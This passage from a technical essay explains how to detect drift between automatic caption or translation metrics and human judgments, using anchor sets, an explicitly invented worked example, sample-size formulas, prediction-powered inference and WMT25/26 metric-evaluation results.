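The last checkpoint scores highest on the metric, but people prefer those in the middle. With 550 comparisons per checkpoint, each human win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The developer therefore can't tell whether step 400 or step 600 is better, but can be fairly sure that step 800 is worse than step 400. If the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest human win rate, that win rate slightly overstates the checkpoint's quality, so its final score should come from new comparisons.

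The stress test needs the fewest people, because anyone can see that a caption repeats "white ball" three times. Ma and colleagues exposed such flaws in five metrics by training a small model on each. Finding no flaws is weaker evidence than finding one, since training a larger model may expose flaws that the small one did not.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs the first three checks in 2026 and again in 2027. Between the two rounds, the makers of models C and D start training on the metric, but the makers of A and B do not. The figures are invented. They show each model's win rate in percent against the same fixed opponent and, for the anchors, how often one old model's caption beat another's.

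| Captions | People, 2026 | Metric, 2026 | Gap, 2026 | People, 2027 | Metric, 2027 | Gap, 2027 | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor set | 62 | 64 | +2 | 61 | 64 | +3 | +1 |
| Model A | 52 | 54 | +2 | 57 | 58 | +1 | −1 |
| Model B | 48 | 47 | −1 | 54 | 54 | 0 | +1 |
| Model C (trained on the metric) | 51 | 53 | +2 | 55 | 66 | +11 | +9 |
| Model D (trained on the metric) | 56 | 57 | +1 | 57 | 69 | +12 | +11 |

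In 2027, the metric puts D 11 points ahead of A, while people rate the two equally.

The metric itself doesn't seem to have changed, because its win rate on the anchors is still 64 percent. The developer should also check the verdicts pair by pair, since changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

A change in human standards doesn't explain the gap either. People's anchor verdicts moved by one point, which is within the margin of error for 700 pairs, and the gaps for A and B barely moved. If people had come to dislike long captions while the metric still favoured them, they would have chosen the longer anchor captions less often, and the gap would also have widened for A and B, provided they wrote long captions.

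The gap widened only for the two models trained on the metric, which suggests gaming rather than a third possibility, that new captions in general have become too difficult for the metric. A and B also wrote new captions in 2027, and the metric tracked their improvement closely.

Chance is unlikely to explain the shifts for C and D. With 1,100 comparisons per model in each year, the change in a gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and both shifts are roughly four times that.

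The table still doesn't prove that training on the metric widened the gap, because C and D may share something else. If they were the only models that wrote 1,000-word captions, a new dislike of very long captions would produce the same figures without showing up in the anchors or in A and B. The developer could check whether the gap remains among captions of similar length. A better test would be to train a second copy of C on a different reward and see whether its gap widens too.

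### How many comparisons it takes

The cost depends on how often the metric and people disagree. Score each comparison 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses, and subtract the human result from the metric's. The difference is 0 when they agree and +1 or −1 when they disagree, and its average is the gap. If they disagree on 35 percent of comparisons and the gap is small, the variance of this difference is about 0.35. A change between two periods contains the random error of both, so the number of comparisons needed in each period is

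n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.35 / shift²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of that size. For a 5-point shift, n is 7.84 × 0.70 / 0.0025, or about 2,200. Halving the shift quadruples n.

In CapArena, GPT-4o's verdicts differed from human votes in about 37 percent of comparisons, including ties, and each human judgment took an average of 142 seconds.

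| What the developer wants to detect | Human comparisons per period | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point shift in one model's gap | 2,200 | 87 |
| A 10-point shift in one model's gap | 550 | 22 |
| A 10-point shift in the gap of any of 14 models | 7,700 | 304 |
| A 5-point shift in people's verdicts on the anchors | 680 | 27 |

The anchors require fewer judgments because people judge the same pairs both times, so only pairs whose verdicts differ between the two rounds add random error. The figure of 680 assumes that verdicts differ on 22 percent of pairs, the rate at which two CapArena annotators disagreed.

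These numbers assume that the comparisons are independent and that the developer tests one model. A developer who tests 14 models at the 5 percent level has about an even chance of at least one false alarm. Correcting for this raises the number of comparisons needed per model by about 80 percent. Ties help the developer if they count as half a win, because a tie against a win then counts as only half a disagreement.

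### Correcting automatic scores with a small human sample

A developer can also make each human judgment go further. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human scores with a large set of automatic ones. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted it to comparing two machine translation systems. For two captioning models, the method works as follows:

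1. Choose a random sample of images and have people score both models' captions for them. Call the average difference between the two models H.
2. Have the metric score the same captions, and call its average difference M_sample.
3. Have the metric score both models' captions for many other images, and call that average difference M_rest.
4. Combine the three:

estimated difference = H + λ × (M_rest − M_sample)

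The bracketed term corrects for chance in which images were sampled. If model A's advantage on the metric is larger on the sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains images that happen to suit A, so the formula lowers A's human result. The developer calculates λ, which sets the size of the correction, from the sample. It is larger when the metric's differences closely follow the human ones.

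A biased metric doesn't bias the result, because for any fixed λ the correction averages to zero over all the random samples the developer could have drawn. For example, if the metric overrates A by 0.09 everywhere, that error is in both M_rest and M_sample and cancels.

Suppose people score the captions for 200 images, and the metric scores those captions and the captions for 5,000 more images. On the 200 images, people score A 0.035 lower than B on average, while the metric scores A 0.055 higher. On the other 5,000, the metric scores A 0.050 higher. With λ = 1, the estimated difference is −0.035 + (0.050 − 0.055) = −0.040. The intervals below assume that the differences for single images have a standard deviation of 0.30 for people and 0.17 for the metric, with a correlation of 0.6.

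| Evidence | Estimated lead of A over B | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | +0.050 | 0.045 to 0.055 |
| People alone | −0.035 | −0.077 to 0.007 |
| Both combined | −0.040 | −0.074 to −0.006 |

The metric and the 200 human judgments together show that B is better, although the metric alone gives a precise but wrong answer and the judgments alone are too few to decide.

When the metric has scored many more images than people have, the share of human work saved is approximately the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36 percent of the work, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9 percent. Even a metric that tends to score the wrong caption higher can save work, because the square of a negative correlation is positive.

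Gao and colleagues tested the method on six collections of human-rated translations from 2022 to 2024, repeatedly drawing small samples and comparing the results with those for the full collection. The 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from GEMBA alone, a language-model judge, contained the true difference about 30 percent of the time. Adding the human sample brought that figure close to 95 percent and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but much less than the learned metric MetricX.

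Gao and colleagues also found that people should score both systems on the same inputs, because using different inputs for each increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16 to 181 percent on average, depending on the collection. With very small samples, the standard test can report too many false differences, so they offer a permutation test as a safer alternative. They did not test the method on captions.

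The human sample has to include every model in the ranking, because the metric's bias differs between models. Suppose that in the worked example people had judged only A and B in 2027. The metric overrated those two by half a percentage point on average, so applying the same correction to D would lower its win rate from 69 to 68.5 percent, while people would have put it at 57. The sample also has to come from each model's current version, since further training can change the bias.

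The same idea reduces the number of human comparisons needed to detect drift. The metric can easily judge thousands of extra comparisons, so most of the remaining random error in the gap comes from the human verdicts. With win rates near 50 percent and 35 percent disagreement between the metric and humans, detecting a 5-point shift then takes about 1,400 human comparisons per period instead of 2,200.

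### A yearly test in machine translation

Machine translation already has such a check. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human judgments of new translation systems and tests metrics against them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics and judges on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair.

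For 14 of the pairs, two annotators judged every translation, each marking its errors and then scoring it from 0 to 100. WMT could therefore treat one annotator's scores as a metric's and compare them with the other's. All annotators also judged a fixed set of control translations, which showed how reliable each was. To save effort, people judged only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently.

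WMT also runs "sentinel" metrics, which are designed to lack information needed to judge a translation. One uses only the source text and another only the translation. If a sentinel does well, the test is too easy or rewards irrelevant patterns.

To measure how well a metric ranks systems, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it calculates how confident the human scores are that one is better, as a p-value, and does the same for the metric's scores. The pair's result is

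1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

and the final figure is the average over all pairs. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs with reference translations. In the middle column, Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems that might have been tuned on metrics and kept mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | Ranking all systems | Ranking systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics | Scoring single translations |
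|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| Command R7B as judge | 0.568 | 0.478 | 0.248 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

COMET is a popular tuning target, and its accuracy rose by 0.06 when the tuned systems were removed. Other metrics in the COMET family also improved, while GPT-4.1, chrF and BLEU barely changed. This is a real case of the worked example's pattern, in which a metric's errors are concentrated among the models trained on it. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

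The evidence is less clear than in the invented table. Removing systems also changes which ones the metric has to distinguish, and Command R7B lost 0.09 even though it is an unlikely tuning target. The consistent rise across the COMET family is therefore more convincing than any single figure.

As in captioning, the best metrics for ranking systems were not the best for scoring single outputs. For the first time in years, the three best on single translations were older metrics not trained on human ratings, including chrF. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes, such as harder texts, longer passages and new languages, but couldn't determine which mattered because WMT had changed all of these at once. A set of old translations carried over from year to year would have helped separate their effects.

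Annotators making fresh judgments also caught systems that an automatic filter had let through even though they translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, for example writing Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. In the Serbian test, the second annotator's scores identified the worst translations with an F-score of 86 percent, compared with 74 for GPT-4.1, 42 for COMET and 17 for chrF.

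Yearly human data also shows how large a difference in metric scores must be before human scores are likely to differ too. Lavie and colleagues calculated that a difference of 0.87 BLEU points is usually statistically significant on BLEU itself, but that it takes 3.0 points for an 80 percent chance that human scores also differ significantly. A developer who tests only for significance on the metric would therefore report many improvements that human raters wouldn't confirm.

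WMT publishes an automatic ranking before the human one is ready. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own translations, and said that the human ranking would supersede it.

### What changed in 2026

For its October conference, WMT (2026) extended its test of metrics to 21 language pairs. Annotators now see three systems' translations at once, and they again mark errors before giving a score from 0 to 100. People or programs now make the reference translations from machine translations, whereas in 2025 professional translators wrote them from scratch.

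Raters may score more consistently when they see three translations together, but their scores are then harder to compare with those from earlier years. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, faced this problem when they entered a judge that has to label translations as free of errors or not. They couldn't know whether the best cut-off score for the 2025 data would suit the new human scores, so they looked for a prompt that worked almost equally well over a range of cut-offs, even if another prompt did slightly better at a single one. Organisers could address the problem by collecting judgments of the same translations with both the old and the new method for one year.

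WMT's contest for finding weaknesses in metrics is closer to the stress test. The 2026 contest has three rounds: teams called "Breakers" write examples that they expect metrics to score wrongly, the metrics' developers score them without knowing which errors to look for, and the Breakers analyse the results. People can test for weaknesses they already suspect, such as high scores for fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, but training a model on the metric may expose weaknesses that nobody thought of.

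*In the Blind* (2026), a study of machine-made reference translations, counts 102,060 human annotation items across 48 systems in the 2026 release. If each item took as long as a CapArena comparison, the total would be about 4,000 hours.

### Limits of the monitoring design

Disagreement between annotators limits what any of these checks can detect. CapArena's annotators disagreed most about models of similar quality. Collecting more votes reduces the random part of this disagreement but doesn't settle whose preferences should count. A panel of graduate students, for example, may not choose the captions that a blind person would find most useful. If the panel's membership changes between periods, its verdicts on the anchors may change even if each annotator's standards stay the same.

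Anchors also lose their value if developers train on them, as happened with the duplicated test captions that Zhang and colleagues found. An organiser can keep part of the anchor set private, but outsiders then can't check those items for mistakes. An organiser who uses a commercial judge must also send the private captions to the company that runs it. One compromise is to publish some anchors after each round and replace them, while keeping enough old ones to link the periods.

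Money and time limit even an established programme. WMT withdrew English–Korean from the 2026 metrics test because it couldn't obtain human evaluations. According to *In the Blind*, only 19 percent of the text–system pairs in the 2026 release have more than one round of annotation.

The main collections of caption ratings don't provide a similar yearly check. Polaris, Nebula and Spica mostly reuse the same ratings for the captions they share, and CapArena collected its votes only once. CapArena's images, captions and votes could serve as the first round of an anchor set, and re-judging 680 of its pairs would take about 27 hours. Adding enough new comparisons to detect a 10-point shift for each of 14 models would bring the total to about 330 hours, compared with the 257 hours CapArena's annotators have already spent.
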